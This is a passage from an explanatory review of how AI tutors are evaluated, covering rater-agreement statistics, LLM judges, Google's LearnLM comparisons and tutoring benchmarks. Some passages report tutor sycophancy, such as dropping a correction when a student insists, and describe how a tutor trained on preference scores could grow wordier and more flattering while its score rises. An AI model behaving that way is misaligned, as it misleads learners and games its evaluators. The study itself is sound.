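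On the whole, these methods show that LearnLM-Tutor did more to involve the student, and the broadest questions gave the clearest result. Small advantages on many teaching moves, each too small to detect when tested separately, may add up to an obvious difference overall. Or raters may have noticed that LearnLM-Tutor asked more questions and liked it better in general because of that. The averages fit both explanations.

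The study also shows why developers shouldn't try to maximise the score on every item in a rubric. The final version of LearnLM-Tutor did worse than earlier versions on not giving answers away too quickly. This was partly deliberate, because Jurenka and colleagues had heard that earlier versions slowed learners down and frustrated them with unnecessary questions, and had trained later versions to ask fewer. Educators' ratings for asking questions appropriately went up significantly.

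### Measuring agreement with Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's kappa compares two raters. Large studies usually have many raters, each of whom sees only some of the replies, and for these the common choice is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is how often two raters differ about the same reply. Expected disagreement is how often two ratings picked at random from all replies in the study would differ. On a seven-point scale, alpha can also count ratings of 2 and 6 as a bigger disagreement than ratings of 5 and 6.

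If raters of the same reply differ 30% of the time and random pairs of ratings differ 45% of the time, alpha is 1 − 0.30/0.45 = 0.33, which means the raters disagree a third less often than they would by chance. Krippendorff advised relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.8.

Like kappa, alpha corrects for agreement expected by chance. Two raters who each say "yes" 90% of the time without reading the replies agree on 82% of them, but chance alone predicts that much agreement, so alpha is about 0. Ratings on many tutoring criteria are similarly lopsided. For example, almost every AI reply is polite.

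The correction can be unfair to careful raters, though. If 95% of ratings are "yes" and raters agree 95% of the time, the disagreement expected by chance is only 9.5%, and alpha is 1 − 0.05/0.095 = 0.47. The same raters would probably get a higher alpha on a mixture of excellent and terrible replies. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz chose the 38 cases for their expert evaluation from the two ends of an automatic score, and agreement on such a set may not carry over to ordinary replies.

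Raters often disagree about the quality of teaching. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues asked five raters which tutor was better in each pair of conversations, and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is usually very close to alpha for data of this kind. It was 0.25 for empathy, 0.22 for engagement, 0.17 for scaffolding and 0.11 for conciseness. MRBench's trained annotators agreed much more, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, but they answered narrower questions about single replies.

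### What low agreement means

Disagreement between raters may simply be noise. Raters get tired, misread a message or click the wrong button, and five turns of conversation may be too little to judge from. Researchers can estimate this noise by showing raters some of the same conversations a week later and counting how often their ratings change.

A vague criterion produces a different kind of disagreement. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues defined conciseness partly as making progress without redundant steps, and told raters to concentrate on progress. The raters seem to have applied this loosely. When the human tutor's full conversation was shorter than MWPTutor's, they called it more concise only 40% of the time, compared with 74% for MWPTutor when its conversation was shorter. They had seen only the first five turns, so this isn't simply a mistake, but they appear to have given MWPTutor credit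 for conciseness because they liked it for other reasons.

A single rater's answers on the four qualities agreed with each other more than different raters' answers on the same quality did, which suggests a halo effect. If so, a better definition of conciseness won't help much unless raters can also judge it separately from the other qualities. Training, examples and narrower questions might make that easier.

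Teachers may also disagree about teaching even when they understand a criterion perfectly. One would always let a student struggle with a fraction problem for a few minutes, while another would show her a common denominator straight away. Jurenka and colleagues make a similar point about training models on human preferences, noting that good teaching is hard to define and that several moves may be equally good at the same moment. Such disagreement usually has a pattern. If the same teachers favour more help across conversations, they probably hold a different view about teaching, and treating their votes as errors loses information about that view.

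Some disagreements that look philosophical are really about missing facts, though, as when two teachers who see only the wrong sum picture different students.

### What averaging more raters can repair

If the disagreement is noise, more raters will help. The Spearman–Brown formula from classical test theory gives the reliability of the average of k raters, where r is the reliability of one:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

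The table uses an alpha of 0.33 as the reliability of a single rater, which is roughly right. Its last column is the square root of the reliability, which is the highest correlation the average rating could have with later learning.

| Raters per reply | Reliability of the average | Highest possible correlation with learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
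| 10 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

Three raters are a big improvement on one, and ten are better still, but each extra teacher adds less than the one before.

The formula assumes that raters err independently. If each rater has a 70% chance of judging correctly whether a hint will help a student, a majority of three will be right 78% of the time. But if the hint is a fluent explanation that seems clear to teachers and confuses the student, each rater might have only a 40% chance of being right. A majority of three would then be right 35% of the time, and a larger panel would be right even less often, though its judgment would seem more authoritative.

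Averaging can't settle a real difference of opinion between teachers. If half a panel score a reply 6 out of 7 and the other half score it 2, the average is 4, which nobody gave. Doubling the panel would only make that average more precise. Reporting how the scores split, and which teachers favoured which reply, would be more informative.

Low agreement on individual conversations matters less when comparing two tutors overall, because errors also cancel out across conversations. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues counted each vote for MWPTutor as +1, each vote for the human tutor as −1 and each tie as 0, then added up the five votes on each pair. For scaffolding, the average total over 210 pairs was 0.55 on a scale from −5 to 5, with a standard deviation of 2.51. The standard error is 2.51/√210, or about 0.17, so the average is more than three standard errors from zero. As a group, the raters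 had a small but reliable preference for the AI tutor's scaffolding, even though they agreed little about individual pairs.

That is good enough to rank tutors, but not to train a model on the scores of individual conversations. By the Spearman–Brown formula, even the five votes combined have a reliability of only about 0.5 for scaffolding.

### Google's later comparisons

After LearnLM-Tutor, Google concentrated on side-by-side comparisons of whole conversations. *LearnLM* (Google's LearnLM Team, 2024) used 49 scenarios covering different subjects, goals and kinds of student. Educators with advanced degrees and at least two years of tutoring experience played the student with one tutor and then with another, for at least ten turns each. About three reviewers from a separate, equally qualified pool read each pair of transcripts, scored each conversation on a rubric, and then said which tutor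 they preferred. The study produced 2,360 conversations and 10,192 expert assessments.

The reviewers preferred LearnLM, Google's new model for learning, to all three models it was compared with. The average strength of preference was 31% over GPT-4o, 13% over Gemini 1.5 Pro (the model Google built LearnLM from) and 11% over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These percentages measure how strongly reviewers favored LearnLM on a seven-point scale, so they aren't win rates.

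In May 2025, the same team ran a larger contest, which it described in *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025). In it, 189 educators played students in 1,333 match-ups between five models, and 206 experts reviewed the results, with an average of 3.2 reviews per match-up. Excluding ties, Gemini 2.5 Pro won 73.2% of its match-ups overall. When reviewers judged which model tutored better, Gemini beat GPT-4o 81.8% of the time, OpenAI o3 74.2%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 71.3% and ChatGPT-4o, the version of GPT-4o then running in ChatGPT, 61.0%.

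To turn many such contests into one ranking, the team used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each tutor a score s and assumes that

probability that tutor i beats tutor j = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

When two tutors have equal scores, reviewers are equally likely to prefer either one. Reviewers prefer a tutor with a 1-point lead about 73% of the time. The model ranks every tutor on a single scale from worse to better, which makes the result easy to publish. If half the reviewers like tutors that explain and the other half like tutors that ask questions, the scores don't show that disagreement.

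Google has a stake in these results. Google's *Learn in newer, deeper ways with Gemini* called Gemini 2.5 "the world's leading model for learning" and cited the arena as evidence. A Google Cloud product page promotes both comparisons. Blinding protected the individual votes from bias towards Google, but Google wrote the scenarios and the rubric and chose which versions of rival models to include.

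Google had trained LearnLM partly on ratings of how well its replies followed instructions about teaching, and it later added LearnLM's capabilities to Gemini 2.5. In the contests, every model received instructions for each scenario and was scored on principles such as active learning and curiosity. A win shows that the training worked and that experienced educators liked the result, but it is weaker evidence that Gemini was the best teacher. Both papers acknowledge that it is unclear how far the ratings translate into learning.

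*StudentBench*, which is more recent and doesn't come from Google, had a different winner. In 2,028 comparisons, 51 GRE tutors chose between two lesson plans that included practice problems and addressed the same student's mistakes. They tended to prefer the plans from Anthropic's models, particularly Opus. This doesn't contradict the arena's result, because *StudentBench* tested newer models and compared lesson plans rather than conversations. But it is a reason not to treat "best for learning" as a general property of a model.

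### When educators and learners disagree

In both of Google's side-by-side studies, the people who played students were less impressed with its models than the reviewers were. In the 2024 study, they clearly preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o, but had no substantial preference between LearnLM and either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the arena, they rated Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o equally good at helping them reach their learning goals, while reviewers of the same conversations ranked Gemini first. One educator said of ChatGPT-4o, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it", but thought it was no good as a tutor.

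The arena team's explanation is that what students find helpful at the time often differs from what is good for their learning. This fits the finding that learners tend to judge their learning by how well they are doing during practice. But everyone in the comparison was an educator or a teaching expert, so it shows how such people's judgments differ when they switch roles, and real students might have judged differently.

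The procedure could also explain part of the gap. In the arena, reviewers filled in a 25-item rubric before stating their preference, which may have reminded them to reward the qualities it listed. One could test this by asking half the reviewers for their preference first.

Role-players in the 2024 study explained their preferences. In a sample of 174 explanations, those who preferred LearnLM mentioned giving away answers more often than those who preferred another model (34% against 19%), usually because the other tutor had done it. They also mentioned being challenged more often (33% against 16%). Those who preferred another model were slightly more likely to mention clarity, the amount of information or the style of conversation. One complained that LearnLM held back answers when the student clearly needed them. That complaint may well have been right, and a reviewer using a rubric that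 favours guidance could easily miss the problem.

Three adults who were learning to program told Jurenka and colleagues that they took pride in doing things themselves and didn't want a tutor to give away too much. In *StudentBench*, AI tutors whose practice problems experts liked best tended to get fewer student complaints about wrong answers, though a complaint doesn't prove that an answer was wrong. The rank correlation was 0.71 for the mathematical part of the exam.

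Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in *SPHERE*, a guide to documenting evaluations of AI systems, that experts can be more reliable judges than non-experts but can also see a system differently from its users. Both views matter for an AI tutor because educators decide whether a school adopts it, as Jurenka and colleagues point out, and learners decide whether to use it again.

Learners can also report things that a transcript doesn't show. Jurenka and colleagues offered LearnLM-Tutor to students on an online programming course and interviewed ten who had used it actively. Nine preferred it to the course's other sources of help, mainly because it replied instantly. Half felt they had to check its answers or couldn't trust them. Three weren't confident they could keep learning to code without it, which is worrying because the tutor is supposed to reduce its help over time.

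## Language models as judges of tutoring

Few developers can afford to collect human ratings every time they change a tutor's prompt, so many have a large language model, called an LLM judge, score the tutor's replies instead. Automatic scoring also makes much larger studies possible. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (Lee and Park, 2026) classified 14,637 replies to 203 students on a university AI course by how much direct help they gave. More than 95% of the replies either explained the material or solved the problem.

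A language model's score is a less direct measure of learning than a teacher's rating, because it is a guess at the rating a teacher would give, which is itself a guess about what will help the student.

### From a prompt to a score

To score reply B on MRBench's rubric, a researcher would do roughly this:

1. Write a prompt that defines each dimension and its labels, usually with an example or two.
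2. Add the conversation so far, the student's line (1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5) and the tutor's reply. Some researchers also add a correct solution, so that the judge doesn't have to find the mistake unaided.
3. Run the model, which returns a label for each dimension, such as "mistake location: no", in a format that a program can read and add up.
4. Ask people to label a sample of the same replies, and calculate how well the judge agrees with them.

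If a judge's scores agree poorly with human scores, the researcher can reword the prompt or try another model. *CSTutorBench* (2026), a benchmark for tutors of block-based programming, went through four versions of its judge's instructions. With the last version, the judge's overall scores were within seven percentage points of the human scores for three of the four tutor models. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for second-language teaching, compares scores from six combinations of judge and prompt with human scores on 48 tasks.

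The more combinations a researcher tries, the more likely the best-scoring one is to fit only that sample. Researchers can guard against this by setting aside some human scores and using them only for a final check.

### Prompted judges, classifiers and reward models

The judges described so far are general models that follow a prompt. They are easy to set up, and a researcher can change the rubric by editing the prompt, but they may not apply a criterion as a teacher would. Maurya and colleagues tested Prometheus2, an open model built for grading other models' output, on MRBench and found it an unreliable substitute for their annotators.

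Another approach is to train a classifier on replies that experts have labelled. The classifier learns how those experts applied the rubric, including any habits that aren't in the rubric. A small model can do this well, but researchers need many labels and have to collect more for each new criterion.

A reward model learns from pairs of replies instead. For each pair, someone has decided which reply is better, and training adjusts the model so that its score for the better reply, s₁, exceeds its score for the worse one, s₂. The usual training loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model:

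loss = −log( 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂)) )

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and falls to 0.13 when the better reply scores two points higher. Developers can then use the scores to train a tutor, so a mistake in the pairs can affect the tutor's behaviour.

*Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) describes a preliminary set of pairs of tutor replies built from MRBench's eight dimensions. Mistake location, guidance and coherence each have a weight of 1, mistake identification and actionability each have 0.5, withholding the answer and human-likeness each have 0.25, and tone has 0.05. A reply that reveals a correct answer still gets half of the 0.25 for withholding the answer.

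If "yes" gets the full weight and "no" gets zero, the likely labels for replies A and B give A 3.93 out of 4.55 and B 3.55. A reward model trained on this pair would learn to prefer A, which finishes the sum. But if the annotator gave B half marks for location because it draws attention to the size of the answer, B would score 4.05, and that one borderline label would change which kind of tutoring the model learns to reward.

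### The BEA 2025 shared task

*Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that provides the most detailed comparison of automatic scorers. More than 50 teams received 2,476 tutor replies with human labels on four of MRBench's dimensions, built scorers using any method they chose, and predicted the labels of another 1,547 replies.

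The main measure was macro F1. For a single label such as "yes", precision is the share of the scorer's "yes" labels that the annotators agreed with, and recall is the share of the annotators' "yes" labels that the scorer found. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the three labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. This matters because some labels are much more common than others. A program that always answers "yes" for mistake identification is right 74% of the time, but its macro F1 is only 0.28, because its F1 is 0.85 for "yes" and zero for the other two labels.

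The table gives the best results as percentages. The baseline always predicts the most common label. The last column shows how many of the baseline's errors the most accurate entry avoided.

| Dimension | Best macro F1 | Best accuracy | Baseline accuracy | Errors avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake identification | 71.8 | 88.0 | 73.6 | 54 |
| Mistake location | 59.8 | 76.8 | 58.1 | 45 |
| Providing guidance | 58.3 | 70.5 | 53.1 | 37 |
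| Actionability | 70.9 | 75.6 | 49.2 | 52 |

These are the best of between 86 and 153 entries for each dimension, so luck probably helped the winners a little.

Automatic scorers were fairly good at telling whether a tutor had noticed a mistake and whether the student had something to do next. They were worse at telling whether the tutor had located the mistake, and worst at judging guidance, which is probably the most important of the four. Judging a hint requires working out what the student misunderstood and whether the hint addresses it, whereas the wording alone often shows that a tutor has noticed a mistake. Every team correctly labelled three replies with explicit phrases such as "It seems like there's a small mistake in your solution." Every team also recognised that "That was a very good try!" gives the student nothing to do.

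Much of the difficulty lay in the middle label, "to some extent". When Kochmar and colleagues merged it with "yes", the best macro F1 scores rose to between 79 and 92. People also find these replies hard to label. The six organisers all labelled the same 83 replies, with an agreement of 0.64 (Fleiss' kappa), so the labels the teams were trying to predict contained some noise.

The conversation that caused the most trouble was about a family of seven sharing 42 cookies, 63 pieces of candy and 21 brownies. The problem asks how much each person gets if everyone gets "the same number of each dessert". The student correctly worked out 6 cookies, 9 pieces of candy and 3 brownies, but rejected this answer because the three numbers were different. GPT-4 told the student "That's correct!" and explained the question. The annotators gave that reply "no" on all four dimensions, apparently because GPT-4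 never told the student that they had misread the problem. That seems harsh, since GPT-4 did clear up the misreading. When a judge and an annotator disagree about a case like this, the judge isn't obviously wrong.

The scorers' error rates also varied by tutor. The teams' predictions differed from the human labels for 42% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies and 37% of the human experts', but only 20% of GPT-4's. A judge that agrees well with people on average can therefore still rank two tutors wrongly, because its error rate can be twice as high for one as for the other.

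Writing style may add to this problem. In a separate track, the best team identified with 97% accuracy which of nine tutors had written a reply, partly by comparing the replies within each conversation. If tutors are that recognisable, a classifier can learn to associate a certain style with good labels. It may then overrate a new tutor just because it writes in that style.

No single method was best for every task. The best system for mistake identification used a prompted model without further training, while the best for guidance used a group of trained copies of a small mathematical language model. In *BLCU-ICALL at BEA 2025 Shared Task*, An, Fu and colleagues (2025), who came first for mistake location, found that training worked best for mistake identification and actionability, and prompting for mistake location.

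### Is a judge as good as an expert?

Benchmark developers often argue that a judge is good enough if it agrees with experts about as well as the experts agree with each other. For *TutorBench*, Srinivasa, Che and colleagues collected three expert ratings for each of 2,475 pass/fail criteria across 250 examples. The experts agreed with each other 75% of the time, and the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with them 78% of the time. On its *TutorBench* leaderboard, Scale AI says the judge aligns with human raters as well as a typical annotator does.

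Neither percentage is corrected for chance. If about half the criteria pass, chance would give 50% agreement and 75% agreement corresponds to a kappa of only 0.5, so the standard the judge matched wasn't very high.

A judge's agreement rate also depends on whether it is compared with individual experts or with their combined verdict. Suppose each expert is right about 85% of the criteria and they err independently. Two experts will then agree 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time, close to the figure for TutorBench. A judge as good as one expert will also agree with any single expert 74.5% of the time, but it will agree with the majority vote of three experts 81% of the time, because the majority is right more often than a single expert. On these assumptions, a judge that agrees 78% of the time is better than a typical expert if it was compared with individuals, and slightly worse if it was compared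 with the majority. The description by Srinivasa and colleagues could refer to either comparison.

They also compared the judge with the majority vote on 1,900 heavily weighted criteria. The judge's F1 was 0.82, and the best single expert's was 0.91 on the 321 criteria that expert had rated. The expert had an advantage because their own vote was apparently one of the three that counted toward the majority vote.

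The judge for *ELBench* (2026), a benchmark for educational uses of language models, has a higher figure on a different measure, quadratic weighted kappa. This measure penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so a four-point disagreement counts 16 times as much as a one-point disagreement. It suits scales where small disagreements are common and don't matter much. The experts averaged 0.856 with each other, and the judge, Qwen3.6, averaged 0.83 with the final human labels. *ELBench* treats the experts' figure as a ceiling for the judge's, but a good judge could score above it if the final labels combine several experts' ratings. Qwen3.6 was also the candidate that agreed best with those labels, so 0.83 may slightly overstate its agreement.

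Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MMTutorBench*, found that a detailed rubric brings an LLM judge's scores closer to experts' scores. Their judge scores replies about handwritten mathematics against a rubric for each problem, based on what a teacher said next in a video. Its scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.725 with the experts' scores, compared with 0.625 for an ordinary LLM judge. Older measures that compare a reply's wording or general meaning with a reference answer had correlations between 0.22 and 0.39. Even with the rubric, the judge's scores left almost half the variation in the experts' scores unexplained.

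The judge's scores therefore capture only some of the value of the experts' scores. Suppose expert scores correlate at 0.5 with later learning. If the judge's scores contain no information about learning beyond what they share with the experts' scores, their correlation with learning will be 0.725 (the correlation between judge and expert scores) × 0.5, or about 0.36.

Other validation figures are weaker evidence than they seem. In *DeepTutor* (2026), human raters and an LLM judge each compared the tutoring system of that name with a rival on ten criteria over 45 sessions. The reported correlation between people and judge is 0.82, but it was calculated over the ten criteria. It therefore shows that the judge favoured DeepTutor most strongly on the same criteria as people did. The judge could still have often disagreed with people about which tutor did better in a particular session.

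A judge with a good overall figure can also be weak on something that matters for teaching. For example, the judge in TutorMoments often misses when a tutor pushes for rigour, which anyone choosing a tutor for strong students would need to know.

### When judges agree with each other

Researchers often add a second judge from another company and report that the two agree. This catches errors peculiar to one model, but judges can also share errors, because language models learn from much the same text and developers tune them in similar ways. If both judges take fluent explanations for good ones, they will both overrate reply A for a student who needed to find her own mistake, and their agreement will look like evidence that the rating is correct.

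*Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) examined language models on tasks from the teaching of schoolchildren. The models' behaviour on one task correlated more strongly with models' behaviour on quite different tasks than with experts' behaviour on the same task. About half of the variation in the models' errors was common to all of them, and combining several models made the misalignment worse. The models' judgments were often negatively related to how much pupils learned.

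Some arithmetic shows why a bigger panel of judges doesn't solve this. If half the variance of each judge's error is shared and the other half is its own, the error variance of the average of k judges, relative to that of one judge, is

0.5 + 0.5/k

With two judges this is 0.75, with ten it is 0.55, and it stays above 0.5 however many judges are added. The formula also can't explain Hardy and Kim's finding that panels did worse than single models. One possible reason is that averaging removes the models' individual errors and makes their shared bias more prominent.

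Agreement on total scores can also hide disagreement on individual criteria. Yang and colleagues scored four tutors with both o4-mini and a Qwen model and report a correlation above 0.98 between the two judges' scores. One tutor, MiMo-VL-7B, got nearly the same total from each, 2.75 and 2.78 out of 6. But o4-mini gave it 0.34 for brevity and 0.72 for coherence, while Qwen gave it 0.59 and 0.58. A developer checking whether this tutor is too wordy would get a different answer from each judge.

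Disagreement between judges can be useful. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) studies tutors that give way when a student insists on a misconception. GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 each labelled the tutor's replies. The paper keeps the cases where they disagreed as a sign of unreliable labels instead of using a tie-break. A researcher could send those cases to a teacher. Teachers should also check a random sample of the cases where the judges agree, because both judges can make the same error. Another reason for human checks is that GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 were also the tutors under test, and language models sometimes favour their own writing.

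### Length and warmth

LLM judges tend to rate longer answers higher. This is a particular problem in tutoring, where a short question is often better than a full explanation. A rubric can also favor longer replies, even when the judge applies it perfectly, if each point covered earns marks.

Srinivasa and colleagues tested ChatGPT's study mode, which OpenAI designed for learning. It scored 46.9%, compared with 55.3% for GPT-5 without study mode. They attribute part of the gap to study mode's tendency to give a partial answer and end with a question, which suits a conversation but not a test that scores a single reply. Even its complete answers were shorter and met fewer of the criteria.

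MMTutorBench takes off one point if a reply is redundant and another if it goes beyond the current step, so long replies tend to score lower. Study mode did poorly on this benchmark too, but here it said too much. In a test on 66 problems, the GPT-4o version of study mode stayed within the current step only 11% of the time, compared with 29% for ordinary GPT-4o. The two results don't contradict each other, because the underlying models and tasks were different, but they show that a low score for study mode can mean it said either too little or too much.

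A simple test for length bias is to add to each reply a couple of sentences that repeat what it already says, then score it again and check that the score doesn't go up.

Warm language causes judges to make a different kind of error. Suppose the fractions student insists that 2/5 must be right because her friend got it too, and the tutor replies, "I can see why that makes sense to you, and it's great that you two are comparing answers!" The reply is kind, but it drops the correction. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* warns that warm, hedged wording makes such a reply hard to tell from an empathetic correction. A judge that gives credit for encouragement may miss the difference. Asking the judge separately whether the tutor still maintains that 2/5 is wrong makes the dropped correction harder to miss.

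### Can a helpfulness score stand in for pedagogy?

Many developers already have a general preference score, which estimates how helpful people would find a reply. This score could fail to identify good tutoring, though using it for that would save a lot of work. For example, suppose seven versions of a tutor differ only in how they teach, and a judge's scores for them span 2 points for pedagogy but at most 0.25 points for helpfulness. The helpfulness scores would barely separate the better tutors from the worse ones.

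The tutors' helpfulness scores would then be close together, even where their pedagogy scores are far apart. The helpfulness score might still rank the seven tutors correctly, but differences that small are easily lost in noise. If scores for individual conversations have a standard deviation of one point on both measures, a gap of 2 points between two tutors is twice its standard error with two conversations per tutor, while a gap of 0.25 points needs 128 conversations per tutor to reach the same ratio.

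Training a tutor on a general preference score could be worse than using the score to choose between tutors. If good and bad teaching earn nearly the same reward, even a slight preference for length or praise can determine what the tutor learns. The tutor might become wordier and more flattering without teaching any better, and its score would still rise. A general preference score is useful for checking that a tutor remains clear and pleasant to use, but developers need a separate score for pedagogy unless they have shown that the general score also tracks good teaching.

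The example is deliberately simple. Real AI tutors also differ in accuracy, clarity and speed, so a helpfulness score may separate them quite well. A wide spread in pedagogy scores can also mislead, if the judge is only recognising the behaviour specified in each version's prompt. A developer can check by asking teachers to rate a sample of conversations from each version, without telling them which is which, and seeing whether they find the same differences as the judge.

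## Benchmarks built from tutoring dialogues

Two tutors are easiest to compare when both answer the same student at the same point in a conversation. Benchmark designers arrange this by cutting an existing tutoring dialogue just after a student's turn and giving the model under test everything before the cut. The model writes the next tutor reply, which human raters, an LLM judge or a trained scoring model then mark. The conversation does not continue after that reply. In the fractions example, the dialogue would stop at 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, and replies A, B and C would be three models' attempts at the next line.

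A developer can run a thousand such items in an afternoon and repeat them after every change to the tutor, which nobody could do with a class of children. But the results depend heavily on which conversations the designers chose and where they cut them off.

### Where the dialogues come from

Much of this work, including MRBench and *MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025), draws on two collections of school mathematics conversations, MathDial and Bridge. MathDial has about 2,900 conversations in which human teachers helped students simulated by a language model to solve word problems. Bridge has 700 snippets of real online lessons by novice tutors, and an expert teacher later rewrote the novice's reply in each one.

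MathDial uses human teachers, but a language model plays the student and may make different mistakes from a child or give them up more easily. Bridge uses conversations with real students, who never saw the experts' rewritten replies. It therefore shows which replies experts prefer, but not how students would have responded to them.

Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver to Tutor*, object that benchmarks built on these collections test little besides correcting errors. For their own benchmark, KMP-Bench, they had language models write 4,600 dialogues covering kindergarten to grade 8. For each of several thousand mathematics problems, a model first wrote harder follow-up questions, wrong solutions to analyse, similar practice problems and answers to common confusions. A model then planned a lesson around this material, and human reviewers checked the plans and rejected 451 (7.6%).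 Finally, a model turned each remaining plan into a conversation. The resulting dialogues cover far more of what tutors do, but a model wrote both the tutor's and the student's turns.

### Solving a problem and teaching it

MathTutorBench tests whether a model that is good at mathematics is also good at teaching it. It has seven tasks:

| Task | What the model receives | What it must produce | Measure |
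|---|---|---|---|
| Problem solving | A word problem | The answer | Accuracy |
| Socratic questioning | A word problem | A guiding question for each step | Word overlap with reference questions |
| Solution correctness | A problem and a student's solution | A verdict, right or wrong | F1 |
| Mistake location | A problem and a student's solution | The first wrong step | F1 |
| Mistake correction | A dialogue containing the student's wrong answer | The right answer | Accuracy |
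| Scaffolding | A dialogue | The next tutor reply | Win rate |
| Scaffolding with instructions | A dialogue and a list of good teaching behaviours | The next tutor reply | Win rate |

Only the last two tasks ask the model to reply to a student. These tasks have no single right answer, so Macina and colleagues trained a reward model to score the replies. They assembled about 8,100 pairs of tutor replies from MRBench's labels and from MathDial, whose teacher turns are labeled by purpose. The better reply in a pair was the one with more of the desired qualities, such as probing what the student understands. Revealing part of the solution counted against a reply.

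The next test of the reward model used 482 examples from Bridge, each with a novice's reply and the expert's rewrite. The model gave the expert's version the higher score 84% of the time. Prompted LLM judges did so less than 70% of the time, and existing reward models trained on general chat preferences did only slightly better than guessing. That last result is evidence that a general helpfulness score can miss good teaching.

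The 84% is less impressive given that the novices in Bridge tended to correct mistakes by giving the answer, while the experts tended to hint or ask. A reward model could tell most of their replies apart just by scoring questions above statements. It would then score reply B above reply A for every student, including one who has never seen a common denominator.

A tutor's win rate is the share of dialogues in which the reward model scores its reply above the human teacher's. The table gives results for six of the eight models, as percentages. (The results list GPT-4o, although the paper's description of the models names the smaller GPT-4o mini.)

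| Model | Solves problems | Locates mistakes | Corrects mistakes | Scaffolding | With instructions | Scaffolding, longer dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60 | 41 | 13 | 64 | 63 | 45 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91 | 56 | 19 | 63 | 70 | 49 |
| GPT-4o | 90 | 37 | 84 | 50 | 82 | 46 |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 94 | 57 | 74 | 64 | 68 | 66 |
| SocraticLM | 73 | 39 | 23 | 39 | 39 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 88 | 47 | 49 | 6 | 7 | 5 |

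Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized for mathematics, solved 88% of the problems, but its replies almost never beat the teacher's. SocraticLM, a version of that model trained for tutoring, did much better at scaffolding and worse at solving. Macina and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between subject expertise and teaching. Those two models fit that description, but LearnLM had the best solving score and tied for the best scaffolding score. Across all eight models, solving and scaffolding scores were almost uncorrelated, with a correlation of about −0.06.

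The two Llama models have almost identical scaffolding scores, even though the larger one was far better at solving problems and at locating mistakes. The smaller one also beat human teachers nearly two times out of three, but it found the right answer only 13% of the time when the dialogue contained a student's wrong one. It seems unlikely that it was a better tutor than the teachers. More likely, it scored well because the reward model responds mainly to the form of a reply, and even a small model can ask a plausible question.

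Shi and colleagues found a similar gap between solving and teaching with a different scoring method. A judge compares the model's reply with the tutor's line in the original dialogue, using criteria based on principles such as questioning, feedback and practice. Gemini 2.0 Flash corrected 96.7% of the student solutions in a separate skills test, but its average win rate on tutor replies was only 41.1%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, corrected 73.2% of the solutions and had a win rate of 54.7%. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest win rate, 73.1%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 72.5%.

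Those win rates are against replies written by a language model, so they don't show how the tutors compare with teachers. KMP-Bench also specifies which principle the tutor should apply in each reply, so it tests whether a model can carry out a teaching move but not whether it can choose one, which is often harder.

The pattern may hold outside mathematics. In *CSTutorBench*, the benchmark for block-based programming, a 30-billion-parameter coding model scored 52%, while an 8-billion-parameter general reasoning model scored 77%. This is weak evidence because the benchmark has only 17 questions.

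### TutorBench and its scores

TutorBench, by Srinivasa and colleagues, has a separate rubric for each prompt. Subject experts wrote 1,490 prompts in biology, physics, chemistry, statistics, calculus and computer science, at high school and Advanced Placement level (US courses roughly equivalent to first-year university). More than half include an image, such as a photo of handwritten work. For each prompt, the model must explain something again to a student who is still confused, assess a student's solution, or give a hint to a student who is stuck.

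Each prompt has between 3 and 39 pass/fail criteria, about ten on average. Critical criteria have a weight of 5, and those that describe serious faults, such as giving away the answer when the task was to give a hint, have a weight of −5. The rest have a weight of 1. A reply's score is the points it earns, minus any penalties, divided by the maximum possible points.

Even with a large penalty for revealing the answer, a thorough reply that reveals it can outscore a brief one that doesn't. Suppose a hint is graded on two criteria worth 5 points each, three worth 1 point each, and one worth −5 for revealing the answer. A reply that meets all the positive criteria but reveals the answer scores (13 − 5)/13, or 62%. A brief hint that doesn't reveal the answer but meets only one 5-point criterion and one 1-point criterion scores 6/13, or 46%.

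The final scores are low partly because the prompts were selected to be difficult. Srinivasa and colleagues first ran every prompt on five models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick, o3 and DeepSeek-R1) and kept only those on which at least three models scored below 50%. A score of 55% therefore doesn't mean that a model gets almost half of ordinary tutoring wrong, since the prompts were difficult for strong models of early 2025. The filter also puts those five models at a slight disadvantage, because it keeps some prompts on which they scored low by chance.

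The first column of scores below comes from the October 2025 paper. The second comes from the latest version of the online leaderboard that Srinivasa and colleagues published with the paper. The leaderboard's newest entries date from spring 2026. Each score has a margin of error of about one point.

| Company | Best score at launch | Newest flagship on the leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 55.7% | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 53.0% |
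| OpenAI | GPT-5, 55.3% | GPT-5.4 Pro, 56.6% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1, 50.8% | Claude Opus 4.6, 53.7% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick, 40.2% | Muse Spark, 68.6% |

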